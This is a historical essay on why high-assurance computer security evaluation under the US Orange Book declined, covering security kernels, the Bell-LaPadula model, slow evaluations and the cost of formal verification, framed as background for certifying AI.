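# Why high-assurance evaluation under the Orange Book declined, and what the causes imply for certified or verified AI

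## What the Orange Book asked for and what became of it

From 1983 to the end of the 1990s, the US Department of Defense rated the security of commercial computer systems against the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which most people called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Its seven classes ran from D, for systems that had failed, to A1, for systems whose makers had proved mathematically that the design obeyed a security policy. A government centre examined the products vendors submitted, and military buyers used the ratings to judge how far they could trust a product with secrets.

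The Orange Book expected the computer industry to work its way up the rating scale, but the industry mostly did not. Vendors earned dozens of ratings in the lower classes and very few in the upper ones, and by the 1990s they were no longer starting projects aimed at the highest classes. The reasons bear on current proposals to have outside evaluators certify AI systems, or to have developers prove such systems safe.

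### Secrets on a shared computer

Early computers ran one job at a time. Users handed in punched cards and came back later for the output, and an agency with classified work could lock the machine in a vault. Time-sharing, which spread during the 1960s, ended that arrangement. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how main memory now held many users' programs and data at once, while the users worked at terminals in other rooms or buildings, out of sight of the operators and each other.

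Universities could accept this, but the armed forces could not. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes two Air Force cases. Lipner worked on the problem from the early 1970s and later ran a high-assurance project at the computer maker Digital Equipment. Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to process those missions on its new mainframes while still letting people without clearances log in. At the Pentagon, the Air Force Data Service Center wanted programmers cleared only to Secret to build models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. Both needed multilevel security, which means keeping data of several classifications on one system whose users are not all cleared for all of it.

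A Defense Science Board task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation reported in 1970 that existing technology could not protect classified data on a machine open to uncleared users. Two years later, a panel under the consultant James Anderson estimated that the lack of machines that could do so cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Test attackers had succeeded whenever they tried to get around a system's controls, and the panel thought that patching the holes was probably futile.

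Roger Schell, an Air Force major, proposed an alternative. Designers would put all the security functions into a security kernel rather than add controls to a finished operating system. The kernel would be a small core that checks every access, protects itself from tampering, and is simple enough for people to analyse fully. If the kernel is correct, errors or even malicious code in the rest of the operating system cannot release a secret. A demonstration kernel commissioned by the Air Force had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Kernels in working systems were larger. The kernel of SCOMP, Honeywell's secure communications processor, had about 10,000 lines of code, with about the same amount of trusted software outside it.

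That outside software led the field to settle on another term, "trusted computing base" (TCB), for all the hardware and software on which a system's security depends. Schaefer (2004), a former chief scientist of the government's evaluation centre, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that designers kept meeting programs that had no protective job but could leak information if they misbehaved. One example was the scheduler, which shares out processor time. Schaefer thinks the vaguer term did some harm by letting designers drop the Anderson panel's demand for simplicity.

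### No reading up, no writing down

On most computers, the owner of a file decides who else may use it, which is called discretionary access control. Under mandatory access control, the system compares a label on the file with the user's clearance, and users cannot override the result.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s, turned the military's mandatory rules into a mathematical model, and most high-assurance systems used it. The model has subjects (users, and the programs running for them) and objects (files and other stores of data). Each has a security level with two parts: a classification *c*, from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and a set *K* of categories, such as nuclear weapons information. In the version that the Department of Defense (1985) wrote into the Orange Book, a subject *s* and an object *o* must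 satisfy these conditions:

- *s* may read *o* only if *c*ₛ ≥ *c*ₒ and *K*ₛ ⊇ *K*ₒ (no reading up)
- *s* may write to *o* only if *c*ₛ ≤ *c*ₒ and *K*ₛ ⊆ *K*ₒ (no writing down)

The ban on reading up is intuitive. The ban on writing down is less obvious, but it stops Trojan horses from leaking data to a lower level without anyone having to find them first. A Trojan horse is a program that hides a hostile function behind a useful one. Suppose an enemy has tampered with a text editor so that it copies whatever it opens into an Unclassified file, and a planner with a Secret clearance uses it to open a Secret flight schedule. The planner is allowed to read the schedule, and discretionary controls don't stop the copy because the editor runs with all of the planner's permissions. But an editor running at Secret may write only to files marked Secret or higher, so the copy fails.

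Bell and LaPadula also showed that security, in their sense, is inductive. If a system starts in a secure state, and every change it permits leads from one secure state to another, it stays secure. This made mathematical proof look practical, because a designer could check each kind of change once instead of tracing every possible history of the machine.

Some programs in real systems have to break the model's rules to do their work. A print spooler, for example, reads files at every level and sends them to queues at every level. Designers exempted these "trusted subjects" and had to show separately that each was harmless. Real systems also had covert channels, which pass information in ways the model does not count as reading or writing. For example, a Top Secret program can open and close an Unclassified file in a pattern. An uncleared program that keeps trying to write to the file is blocked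 at some moments and succeeds at others, and it reads the pattern as ones and zeros. Developers in the 1970s found that they could slow such channels but not remove them all.

### Ratings from D to A1

For most of the 1970s the Pentagon paid contractors to build secure systems. At the end of the decade Stephen Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the plan so that the government would publish criteria and commercial vendors would build ordinary products to meet them. A new body inside the National Security Agency, founded in 1981 and soon named the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), would evaluate the products. Its teams, which included staff from non-profit contractors such as MITRE, examined American vendors' products free of charge. Products that passed went onto an Evaluated Products List. Vendors could advertise a listing, and procurement officers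 could require a given class in their specifications. But a rating covered only the product, and an agency still had to approve the whole installation before putting classified data there.

Some at MITRE had wanted vendors to choose from a menu of features and assurances to suit each application. Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, argued that procurement officers didn't know how to compare security designs and needed a single scale of ratings. He won, so each class specified both a set of security features and how much evidence was required that they worked.

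Class D was for evaluated products that did not meet the requirements of any higher class. A C1 system had passwords and let owners control access to their files, which was enough for cooperating users whose data all had the same sensitivity. C2 added individual accountability. The system had to log who did what, allow or refuse access down to the single user, and ensure that newly allocated storage held no data from its previous user. Commercial systems of the day came close to C2 but did not always meet it. The first public draft of the criteria gave IBM's add-on package RACF as an example of a C2 candidate, but in 1984 it received the only C1 rating ever awarded. Lipner remembers the obstacle to C2 as leftover data in storage, while Schaefer remembers it as an audit log that IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off.

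B1 required labels, mandatory rules over a defined set of users and files, and an informal statement of the security policy. B2 required a formal policy model, extended the mandatory rules to everything in the system, and made developers search for covert channels and separate the security-critical parts of the TCB from the rest. B3 required developers to remove everything from the TCB that security did not need, until it met the three demands on a security kernel. A1 required the same features as B3 but added a requirement for proof. The summary of the classes reprinted in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) rates B2 systems as relatively resistant to penetration and B3 systems as highly resistant.

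The big step between Orange Book classes was from B1 to B2. A vendor could reach B1 by adding labels to an existing operating system. *A Stab at A2 Criteria*, by the NSA officer Jelen and a colleague whose name the agency has redacted, notes that B2 required attention to the architecture from the start. The paper interprets classes C1 to B1 as protecting mainly against accidents, and B2 to A1 as protecting increasingly against deliberate attack by users. Classes B2, B3 and A1 count as high assurance.

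### Why A1 stopped at the design

The evidence for an A1 system covered three levels: the security model, in most cases Bell and LaPadula's; a formal specification of exactly what each function of the TCB does; and the program on its hardware. A design proof shows that the specification is consistent with the model, and a code proof does the same for the program and the specification. For A1, developers had to supply the design proof, using formal techniques wherever tools existed, but only had to show informally that the program matched the specification.

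Suppose the specification of a "read file" function requires comparing labels before any data moves. The design proof can establish that a system built to this specification never allows reading up. But if a programmer forgets the comparison in one rarely used branch of the code, the system can allow reading up even though the proof is still valid.

The drafters knew this and had planned a further class. The first public draft, of May 1982, put a class A2 above A1 under the title "Verified Implementation", which required machine-checked proof that the program conformed to the specification. It placed A1 just at the state of the art and A2 well beyond it, and gave no example of an A2 system. The final draft of January 1983 still included A2, but the drafters removed it before they published the Orange Book that August. According to Schaefer, it made no sense to define a class that nobody could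 meet and that would have to be redefined if the technology ever arrived. A page of speculation headed "Beyond Class (A1)" replaced it. Jelen and his colleague add that the drafters wanted at least three worked examples of any technique before requiring it, because they thought it unfair to make vendors do research to sell a product.

Code proof was far from practical, according to figures in MacKenzie and Pottinger. The Encrypted Packet Interface, one of the few projects to finish such a proof, had a little over 4,000 lines of code, and its specialists each verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that pace, the SCOMP kernel alone would have taken one specialist roughly 7 to 20 years. Probably fewer than 200 people had the skill to do this work. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a kernel for the Unix operating system and stopped after completing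 35 to 40 per cent of the verification.

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built one of the leading theorem provers, rejected the compromise. They wrote in 1985 that a program with a verified design deserved no trust until somebody had shown that the running program implemented the design. They especially scorned projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied in effect that a code proof is worthless if the specification is wrong, that design flaws were the most useful thing to look for, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its vendor would be three or four releases ahead.

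Neumann had the stronger case about what was feasible, but the danger that Boyer and Moore described was real. On early projects at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, the programmers finished before the specifiers, who ended up deriving the specification from the finished code. The company did better on Blacker, a set of network security devices that reached A1 in 1991, by making the proof team read the programmers' code as well. An A1 rating could therefore mean a good deal, but it still depended on people reading the code carefully to check that it matched the specification. Jelen and his colleague later proposed an A2 class that would have extended verification to the source code, but the NCSC never added one.

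### The expected climb and the record

The NCSC expected vendors to bring in their existing products at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build the B2, B3 and A1 systems that multilevel security needed. The Orange Book was meant to put the lowest class of each division within reach of a good product from the division below. NCSC staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" because they assumed vendors would soon move on to the higher classes. According to Lipner, they regarded B2 and above as the interesting part of the work and assumed that customers would want the resulting systems.

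His table of evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998 shows the outcome. The split at 1990 below is based on his account of what vendors had finished by then.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

Of the 76 evaluations, 60 were at C2 or B1 and 15 at B2 or above. The table counts new versions of the same system separately and includes some database and network components, so the number of distinct high-assurance operating systems is well below 15. By 1990 the only two were SCOMP and Honeywell's commercial version of Multics, a time-sharing system that had begun as a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The third high-assurance rating of those years went to a local network product. Lipner points out that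 repeat evaluations also exaggerate the growth at B1.

Of the 15 high-assurance evaluations in the table, 12 came after 1990, but they resulted from decisions made years earlier, so they don't show that high assurance was doing well by then. Work on Blacker began in 1984, seven years before its rating. Several of the later ratings went to new versions of SCOMP, and two went to Secure Xenix, which IBM had built in the mid-1980s and then given away to a security consultancy. Digital Equipment cancelled its own high-assurance system, the last attempt by a major vendor, in 1990. Lipner writes that new starts on systems aimed at B2 or above ceased around the same time. He made the decision to cancel Digital's system, so he is not a detached witness, but his account agrees with that of MacKenzie and Pottinger, who found design proof no more common in the mid-1990s than ten years earlier.

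Meanwhile, the lower classes grew, helped by a government policy known as "C2 by '92". Orange Book evaluation continued until the international Common Criteria replaced it at the end of the decade. The catalogue entry for the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the set of coloured volumes that included the Orange Book, gives 1 January 2000 as the withdrawal date.

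"Decline" is thus a slightly misleading word, because high-assurance systems were never common. It covers two events, which may have different causes: the supply of B2, B3 and A1 systems that the NCSC expected never came, and companies then stopped starting projects to build them. The NCSC was rating growing numbers of C2 and B1 products over the same period, so a good explanation has to identify something that hindered the higher classes more than the lower ones.

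Participants and historians have offered five explanations for the decline of high-assurance evaluation. The first is that evaluation took so long that products were out of date by the time they were rated. The second is that high-assurance systems were expensive to build and too few customers would pay for them. The third is that computing moved from shared mainframes to personal computers and networks, which left vendors with secure versions of a kind of machine that people were ceasing to buy. The fourth is that the criteria focused on classified data leaking between levels, when most users had other worries. The fifth is that the government did not support high assurance with steady funding and purchasing, and restricted exports of the products it had encouraged vendors to build.

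## Years of evaluation and products that went out of date

Vendors complained about slow evaluations throughout the 1980s, and some people on the government's side came to agree with them. Daniel Faigin, who built software tools for the evaluators, wrote in *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013) that the process "took far too long". According to this explanation, a vendor could run out of money or patience before an evaluation finished, and even a successful evaluation ended with a rating for an old version of the product.

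### From application to listing

The Trusted Product Evaluation Program was the part of the NSA that ran evaluations for the NCSC. By 1996, according to its *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ* (1996), a vendor had to start with a written proposal that described the product and showed that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies were likely to buy it, because the law barred the program from evaluating products not intended to protect classified data. If the program accepted the proposal, a team checked whether the design and paperwork were complete. A vendor that fell short could get advice from the evaluators or outside contractors.

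Once the vendor seemed ready, about five evaluators spent seven to ten days on an "intensive preliminary technical review", usually at the vendor's site. They heard presentations, read the documents and test plans, and reported on whether the product was fit to evaluate. A product that passed still had to wait until evaluators were free. The vendor then taught the team how the system worked internally, and the team analysed the design and ran the vendor's tests and its own. For products aiming at B2 or above, it also read the code. Senior evaluators reviewed the results before the product went onto the Evaluated Products List.

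The program expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year from the preliminary review to the final one. It said that evaluations for the higher classes took longer, but gave no figure. The estimate excluded vendors' preparation time, which varied a great deal. It also reflected a reformed procedure. Earlier evaluations had run longer because vendors were still repairing their documents and tests during the evaluation, and the program designed the preliminary review to limit these repairs. Few evaluations from the 1980s have both a start and a finish date on record. Blacker's A1 evaluation took five years.

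### Thirty-three months for Multics

Multics has the fullest record, thanks to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, which gathers recollections from people on both sides. The Orange Book had used Multics as its model for B2, so many in the field expected it to pass easily. Formal evaluation began in December 1982, eight months before the Orange Book came out. The NCSC awarded the B2 rating in September 1985, after 33 months, and published its final report in June 1986. Bull, which had taken over Multics from Honeywell, cancelled the product that same month.

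Honeywell caused some of the delay itself. In February 1984, fourteen months into the evaluation, Margulies told colleagues at the company that the schedule was still uncertain and that Multics had enough deficiencies to leave it in division C (*A B2 Security Evaluation for Multics*, 1984). Honeywell had not analysed the system's covert channels. It had no test suite for the security functions, and its design documents were incomplete and in places wrong. The core of the system logged refused attempts to open a file but not successful ones, and operators did not have to identify themselves. Honeywell didn't have the staff to write the missing tests, so the evaluators volunteered to write most of them. Margulies did not consider the demands unreasonable, and he thought the company would have counted most of the items as defects anyway.

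Van Vleck thinks the B2 effort may have kept Multics alive for a few more years, and there is no sign that the slow evaluation killed it.

### Words that the authors read differently

Other delays came from the text of the criteria. Schaefer recalls that evaluators at first asked the people who had written the Orange Book what a phrase meant. The writers found that they often disagreed, although they had seen no ambiguity while writing. For example, a C2 system could apply its controls to a "defined subset" of the programs and files on the machine. Evaluators asked what rules applied when a program outside the subset tried to open a file inside it, and whether the system had to log everything such a program did. According to Schaefer, the NCSC put off decisions on questions like these for months at a time, until nearly everyone agreed.

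The NCSC's management refused to change the criteria after August 1983, even to correct them. It was trying to persuade the armed services and other agencies to accept them as a Defense Department standard, and new wording would have reopened the negotiations. The negotiations lasted until December 1985, and in the meantime Schaefer and his colleagues had to defend requirements they knew were flawed.

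The first public draft named real or planned systems that ought to qualify for each class, but the NCSC removed these examples from a later draft. Lipner argues that their absence forced or allowed evaluators to interpret the requirements without reference to any real system. But the examples would have resolved few questions of interpretation, because some did not meet the requirements they were supposed to illustrate. KVM/370, one of the candidates for A1, divided an IBM mainframe into several virtual machines and kept them apart. Its kernel could not identify which person inside a virtual machine was opening which file, and even C1 required control over individual users, so on Schaefer's reading it would have received a D.

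IBM's RACF, the draft's example for C2, also fell short and received a C1. Lipner says the available documents give no reason. He remembers the obstacle as leftover data, which IBM's engineers had decided not to clear because doing so would slow the system too much. ACF2, a competing product, did clear it and earned a C2 at about the same time. Schaefer instead remembers the obstacle as the audit log, which customers could switch off to make the system faster. He presented IBM with its certificate, and recalls that he and the NCSC's director were more embarrassed about the result than IBM's representative was.

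Both requirements first appeared at C2, so RACF may have failed both, and in either version IBM put performance ahead of the rating. Neither version depends on obscure wording, and Lipner thinks anyone who read the Orange Book should have foreseen the problem with leftover data. RACF is therefore a poor example of ambiguity, but vendors did learn from it that a mention in the draft didn't guarantee a product would pass. Many of them had been discussing their products informally with government experts for years and believed they knew what passing required.

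### Rulings that became case law

To keep evaluations consistent, NCSC officials Dan Edwards and Mario Tinto decided that evaluators should document their technical decisions and treat them much as courts treat precedents. The NCSC issued official rulings, called "interpretations", on what requirements meant. According to a 1996 description by the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, a group of experienced evaluators drafted each ruling, took comments from vendors and others, and revised it, sometimes through several rounds, before announcing it.

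Much of the argument took place on Dockmaster, a Multics system that the NCSC ran for evaluators, vendors and consultants. Its "Criteria Discussion" forum opened in 1985 and gathered more than 2,500 entries over the next 15 years. Lipner found people debating whether the channels programs use to exchange messages were "named objects", which a C2 system had to control. They also debated how far the login and auditing rules covered operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up tapes and printouts. In March 1988 one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

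Schaefer writes that this process "made slow look fast in comparison", and that interpretations took anywhere from weeks to years. Vendors often needed an interpretation before they could settle a product's architecture, and a wrong guess was very expensive to undo. Their evaluation teams could not safely advise them in the meantime, because the interpretation might contradict the advice.

The rulings also made the criteria stricter, which Schaefer calls "criteria creep". In his experience, interpretations always added requirements instead of just clarifying existing ones, and the additions applied to evaluations already under way. In Van Vleck's collection, Earl Boebert, who managed the Multics B2 project at Honeywell, gives a different reason for the creep. He argues that evaluators interpret any criteria in light of the threats they know about, which keep getting worse. A vendor who applies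 in 1983 therefore has to spend more than a competitor spent in 1981 to get the same rating. The evaluators can freeze their interpretations and approve systems that are already obsolescent, or they can make the 1981 vendor go through evaluation again. Boebert says the NCSC never solved this problem. Better drafting would have reduced the creep Schaefer describes, but not the creep caused by worsening threats.

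Evaluators also began to demand more paperwork. At C2 and B1 the Orange Book required only brief design documents, mainly a statement of how the system protected data and descriptions of the interfaces between its modules. By the mid-1980s, Lipner writes, evaluators were insisting on much more because they could not understand the systems well enough from these documents alone. Vendors' existing documents were often patchy or out of date, so the vendors added staff or hired contractors to write new ones. The evaluators read the new documents, but the vendors' developers did not work from them.

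A former vendor employee told Lipner about an argument over a computer that did only administrative work. The evaluators required it to isolate its TCB from other software, although it ran no other software and had no ordinary users. The former employee thought the evaluators made up an interpretation when a system did not fit their idea of how a product should work.

### Who did the evaluating

In the early 1980s, few people in the United States had years of experience in computer security, and many of those who did preferred building products to evaluating them. The NCSC and its contractors hired young computer science graduates and trained them. Vendors complained to Schaefer that the evaluators knew less than the developers whose work they judged. The NCSC had hoped to show vendors how to get around design problems, but its teams rarely did. Vendors did not trust the advice, and government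 staff had to avoid seeming to give a company contractual orders.

Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist who joined the evaluation as a consultant, recalls in Van Vleck's collection that nobody on the evaluation teams ever worked on one system full time. The team would test Multics for a while and then turn to other projects.

In the upper classes, evaluators also had less guidance on when they had done enough. Schaefer remembers at least two evaluations, one at A1 and one at B2, in which he pressed senior management to break a stalemate. In such cases, the vendor needed income from the product to avoid disbanding its development team. Schaefer has described the trouble over Multics as an "evaluator revolt" and accused the evaluators of going out of their way to find fault.

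Sibert disputes this. He says senior staff remembered Multics as it had been ten years earlier and were surprised to hear what the actual product lacked. He argues that the missing features broke explicit requirements, and that any other intent should have been written into them. He also says the team made many compromises to finish and was not obstinate. It accepted promises of later tests and documents, which Honeywell never delivered because the product had been discontinued.

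The penetration tests support Sibert's case for caution. He started them in early 1984 confident that the team would find nothing serious. After the first day's discussion he wrote an attack that worked, and the team went on to find five flaws that each let a logged-in user take over the system. All were programming mistakes that Honeywell could easily correct. An evaluation that relied on the reputation of Multics would have missed them. But the search took one or two person-years, spread over about six months, so it accounts for only a small part of the 33 months. Schaefer accepts that the evaluations of Multics and SCOMP, Honeywell's A1 system, uncovered real technical problems, but he complains that arguments over imprecise wording took up so much of the time.

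### A rating for one release

The Multics rating covered release MR11.0 with changes made for B2. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986), it applied only if the customer set the system up in the most secure way the manual described and ran it on one of two Honeywell machines. Strictly speaking, a product was no longer rated once its vendor changed anything in it.

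Vendors could hardly stop fixing and improving their systems during evaluation. Schaefer says that evaluations took so long that the rated version was several maintenance releases behind the one on sale. Peter Neumann had made the same objection to proving whole systems correct. An unnamed participant from the 1980s, replying to Faigin, remembers evaluated products as typically years behind the market and often limited to configurations that nobody could use in practice.

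When Margulies wrote in early 1984, the NCSC had not yet decided how to deal with new releases. In 1987 it introduced the Ratings Maintenance Program (RAMP) to handle them. The NCSC trained some of the vendor's staff as security analysts, who examined each change for its effect on security, reran the tests and presented the results to a board of experts. The board then recommended whether the new version should keep the rating. The evaluators expected this to take far less time than a fresh evaluation.

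RAMP applied only to systems rated B1 or below. During Schaefer's time at the NCSC, the staff could not agree on how to apply it at B2 and above, and he does not say why. One likely difficulty is that the evidence for a high-assurance system concerned the whole system. A change to one routine could open a covert channel through another, or mean that an A1 program no longer matched its specification. To rule this out, the vendor's analysts would have had to redo much of the original analysis.

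After Multics received its rating, every change to its security software went through the normal code review, a second review by people trained in the B2 requirements, and a set of security tests whose output specialists checked by hand. Gary Dixon, who was responsible for these special reviews for about two years, told Van Vleck that they found very few problems and made changes more costly.

In 1991 the National Research Council suggested that independent reviewers assess a product's design before release and its implementation afterwards, based on experience in the field. The product would reach the market sooner, and later versions would be easier to handle than under RAMP, but the first customers would not get the full benefit of evaluation. That might suit the commercial buyers the council had in mind, but an agency that kept secrets on the machine could not wait for users to discover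 the flaws.

### Why delay did not stop C2

Schaefer concludes that the long, overcautious process eventually drove vendors away, mainly because they could not tell how much an evaluation would cost or when it would end. He also recalls that some vendors dropped projects because the hardware had become obsolete during evaluation. As the NCSC's chief scientist, he was in a position to know, but he does not name the projects, and he had been a party to the dispute with the evaluators.

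The main difficulty for his view is that if delay were enough to drive vendors away, it should have driven them away from C2 too. Most of the disputes Lipner describes, over named objects, operators and design documents, concerned products in the lower classes, C2 and B1, and those products also aged while their vendors waited. Yet from 1991 on the NCSC completed nearly three times as many evaluations in those two classes as it had before. Lipner, who cancelled Digital Equipment's VAX security kernel, attributes the shortage of high-assurance products largely to a lack of customers.

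Delay may still have done more harm in the upper classes, where evaluations took longer and vendors could not use RAMP to keep a rating current. Most vendors seeking a C2 rating submitted their standard operating system, which they could keep selling to other customers during the evaluation. A company with a separate high-assurance product had to keep paying its development team while it waited, with little or no revenue from the product. How long it could afford to wait depended on how many buyers it expected at the end. Each year of delay raised the price those buyers would have to pay and made the machine older.

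## The cost of high assurance and the shortage of buyers

The usual economic explanation is that high assurance cost too much for the few customers who wanted it. This combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that specifications, proofs and analysis made a secure system far more expensive to build than an ordinary one. The second is that few customers would have bought a secure system even at an ordinary price. Better tools could have solved a cost problem but would have done little to increase demand.

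Early forecasts of the extra cost were low. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a 1967 talk by Bernard Peters of the NSA about the monitor, the part of a time-sharing system that keeps users' programs apart. Peters thought a properly designed monitor would probably cost at most 10 per cent more than a barely adequate one. He meant careful design and testing, not mathematical proof.

### What LOCK cost

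The most detailed public accounts of an A1 design come from LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel. The NCSC started the project to build a general-purpose system that would meet or exceed A1. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and spun off the team two years later as Secure Computing Corporation. By 1992 the work had cost about $23 million. Federal contract rules required staff to log their hours against more than 300 tasks, and government auditors checked the records. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith 2001) sorts those hours by type of work. Smith worked for Secure Computing, and senior colleagues reviewed the sorting.

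LOCK's TCB had 115,887 lines of code. Designing, writing and testing it in the ordinary way took 64,448 hours. The extra tasks for A1 added 37,581 hours, or about 58 per cent. The team spent 21,635 of those hours on formal specifications of the security policy and the design, 6,729 on proving that the two agreed and on analysing covert channels, and 9,217 on comparing the specifications with the code.

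| Part of the project | Ordinary hours | Assurance hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCB software | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| Unix layer on top of the TCB | 18,250 | 0 | 0% |
| System engineering | 28,848 | 0 | 0% |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

The assurance hours for encryption went towards a separate government approval of LOCK's built-in encryption device, which the Orange Book did not require. Excluding those hours, the A1 tasks added about 22 per cent to the project's software labour.

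Smith thinks the 58 per cent may be somewhat too high, because some of the system engineering and testing hours also belonged to the TCB. On the other hand, LOCK did not finish everything A1 required. The team compared specifications with code only for the data structures and two of the TCB's services, and LOCK never went through an A1 evaluation. Evaluation was free, but the evaluators might have demanded expensive revisions to the documents, and a struggling new company could not take that risk. In *TCSEC*, a conference talk, Smith (2013) recalls that the company expected the NSA to pay because the project was the agency's own, but that the NSA was not prepared to when the time came.

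The hours come from only one project, LOCK, and leave out indirect effects, such as redesign after a failed proof or debugging avoided by finding a flaw early. Roger Schell, who had originally proposed the security kernel, told Smith that LOCK's numbers were completely different from what he had seen on other A1 projects, notably Blacker. Schell concluded that LOCK had not followed the A1 process correctly. He had no documents to support this, and Smith replies that published, peer-reviewed accounts of LOCK contradict him.

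### What the extra hours bought

The LOCK team recorded how it found each flaw in the multilevel security mechanisms, so Smith could set results against effort.

| Activity | Share of hours spent looking for flaws | Share of multilevel security flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 19% | 21% |
| Formal specifications | 27% | 25% |
| Proofs | 8% | 25% |
| Comparing specifications with code | 12% | 18% |
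| Integration, testing and debugging | 34% | 11% |

Formal specification, proof and comparison with the code together accounted for 68 per cent of the flaws found and 47 per cent of the hours. Proofs appear to have found the most flaws per hour, but nobody can attempt a proof without first writing the specifications. The figures understate the value of testing, because the LOCK team gave it a low priority and never systematically tested every kind of access between security levels. When the team did so for a later product built on LOCK, it found numerous flaws in the same mechanisms.

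That product was the Standard Mail Guard, which passed e-mail between Secret and unclassified networks. Secure Computing spent about $9 million on it and installed the first one in 1994. During one 90-day period, the developers, testers and assurance team found about 205 flaws. Only 24 of them, or 12 per cent, were flaws in multilevel security, the kind that the formal methods could find. (The abstract of Smith's paper gives 14 per cent, which does not match the paper's table.) The assurance team found 39 flaws, or 19 per cent of the total. It accounted for between a quarter and a third of the combined assurance and testing effort, so it found fewer flaws per hour than the testers did.

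Formal methods were unlikely to find most of the other flaws, because the formal specifications did not cover reliability or performance. LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use despite its proofs, and about half the work of turning it into a mail guard went into making it faster and more stable.

The mail guard also made the early proofs largely irrelevant. People on the Secret network had to be able to send unclassified messages to the other network. The Bell–LaPadula rules forbid this, so the guard's software bypassed the multilevel controls. The proofs established that the system enforced those controls except where privileged software bypassed them, so they did not cover the guard's main job. Later releases extended the formal policy to describe how the guard should behave.

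A customer who paid the premium for an A1 system got good evidence about leaks between security levels, but almost none about whether the machine would run for a week without crashing.

### The price of proving the code

LOCK's figures cover a design proof, and a code proof would have taken far more work. Specialists on the Encrypted Packet Interface, which used the same verification system as LOCK, Gypsy, managed two to six lines a day. At that rate, proving the code of LOCK's TCB would have taken about 19,000 to 58,000 person-days. With eight-hour days, that is 2.4 to 7.2 times as many hours as the team spent writing the software. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills, and if all of them had worked on nothing else, they would have needed roughly five to fourteen months for this one system. The daily rate comes from a much smaller program, so the true figure could be quite different,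 but no plausible correction would make a code proof affordable for a commercial vendor.

Even the design proof was difficult with the available tools. The team first tried to write its lowest-level specifications in Gypsy, but they became too complex for the software. Of the Gypsy text the team did write, 61 per cent was lemmas, intermediate results included only to help the automatic prover. Proofs ran for so long that one mathematician used three computers to check three at once. Some of the staff also doubted that Gypsy's proof checker was sound, and the machine proofs were too long to check by hand. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians to read.

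Hiring for the assurance team was also difficult. Its members generally needed a graduate degree and an unusual aptitude for mathematics, whereas testers were easy to find and useful after limited training. Smith concluded that formal assurance would cost more than most software projects could afford, although he thought the tools had improved dramatically by 2001.

### Fewer than thirty sales

The original version of SCOMP, Honeywell's A1 system, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 per cent larger than for a B3 one, so the company dropped the formal work and aimed for the lower rating.

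LOCK's figures suggest that this was a sensible decision. If a B3 product just recovered its development costs, 5 per cent more sales at the same price would pay for about 5 per cent more development, but LOCK's A1 tasks added about 22 per cent. This comparison combines figures from two systems, and a B3 rating would have required some of the same work. Still, the extra cost would have had to fall by about three quarters before A1 paid for itself. The calculation explains why a vendor might stop at B3, but not why so few vendors reached B3.

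IBM gave up on Secure Xenix, a version of Unix intended for a B2 rating, before it was rated. In 1989 IBM transferred the product to Trusted Information Systems, the consultancy of Stephen Walker, the former Pentagon official who had turned the government towards commercial products. Luckenbaugh, the lead developer from 1984, recalls in *Government-Issue UNIX?* (2025) that the transfer was a sale, not a gift. He blames the evaluation, saying IBM "just gave up" after dozens of rounds of "bring me a rock", a game in which the person asking rejects each rock without explaining what was wrong with it.

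Secure Xenix is therefore evidence for slow evaluation at least as much as for weak demand, although IBM might have been more patient if it had expected large sales. The system was still under evaluation in July 1989, when Gwyn (1989), in *gov't certified "secure" Unix*, predicted a rating no earlier than mid-1990. It eventually got one, but in October 1998 a contributor to the Firewall Wizards mailing list, apparently speaking for the system's owner, wrote that the company was no longer actively marketing or developing it.

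### Requirements that buyers dropped

Vendors had reason to expect better sales. The Anderson panel put the Air Force's losses at $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme to end them. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) notes that Schell and a colleague repeated the $100 million figure in 1974 as a potential saving. If that figure was right, a project as expensive as LOCK would have paid for itself in about three months.

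But the figure reflected computer prices in the early 1970s, and it covered the whole Air Force. An office buying a secure computer would have paid the full price and received only a small part of the savings. This may be one reason the large estimated loss did not lead to many orders.

A participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies' requests for proposals would imply strict security requirements, which the agencies then waived or watered down. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk*, describes several ways this happened. Vendors sometimes objected that a strong security requirement limited competition. An agency short of money could make security an option that did not count when it compared bids. The Air Force's computer buying office dropped even a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming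 machines were available.

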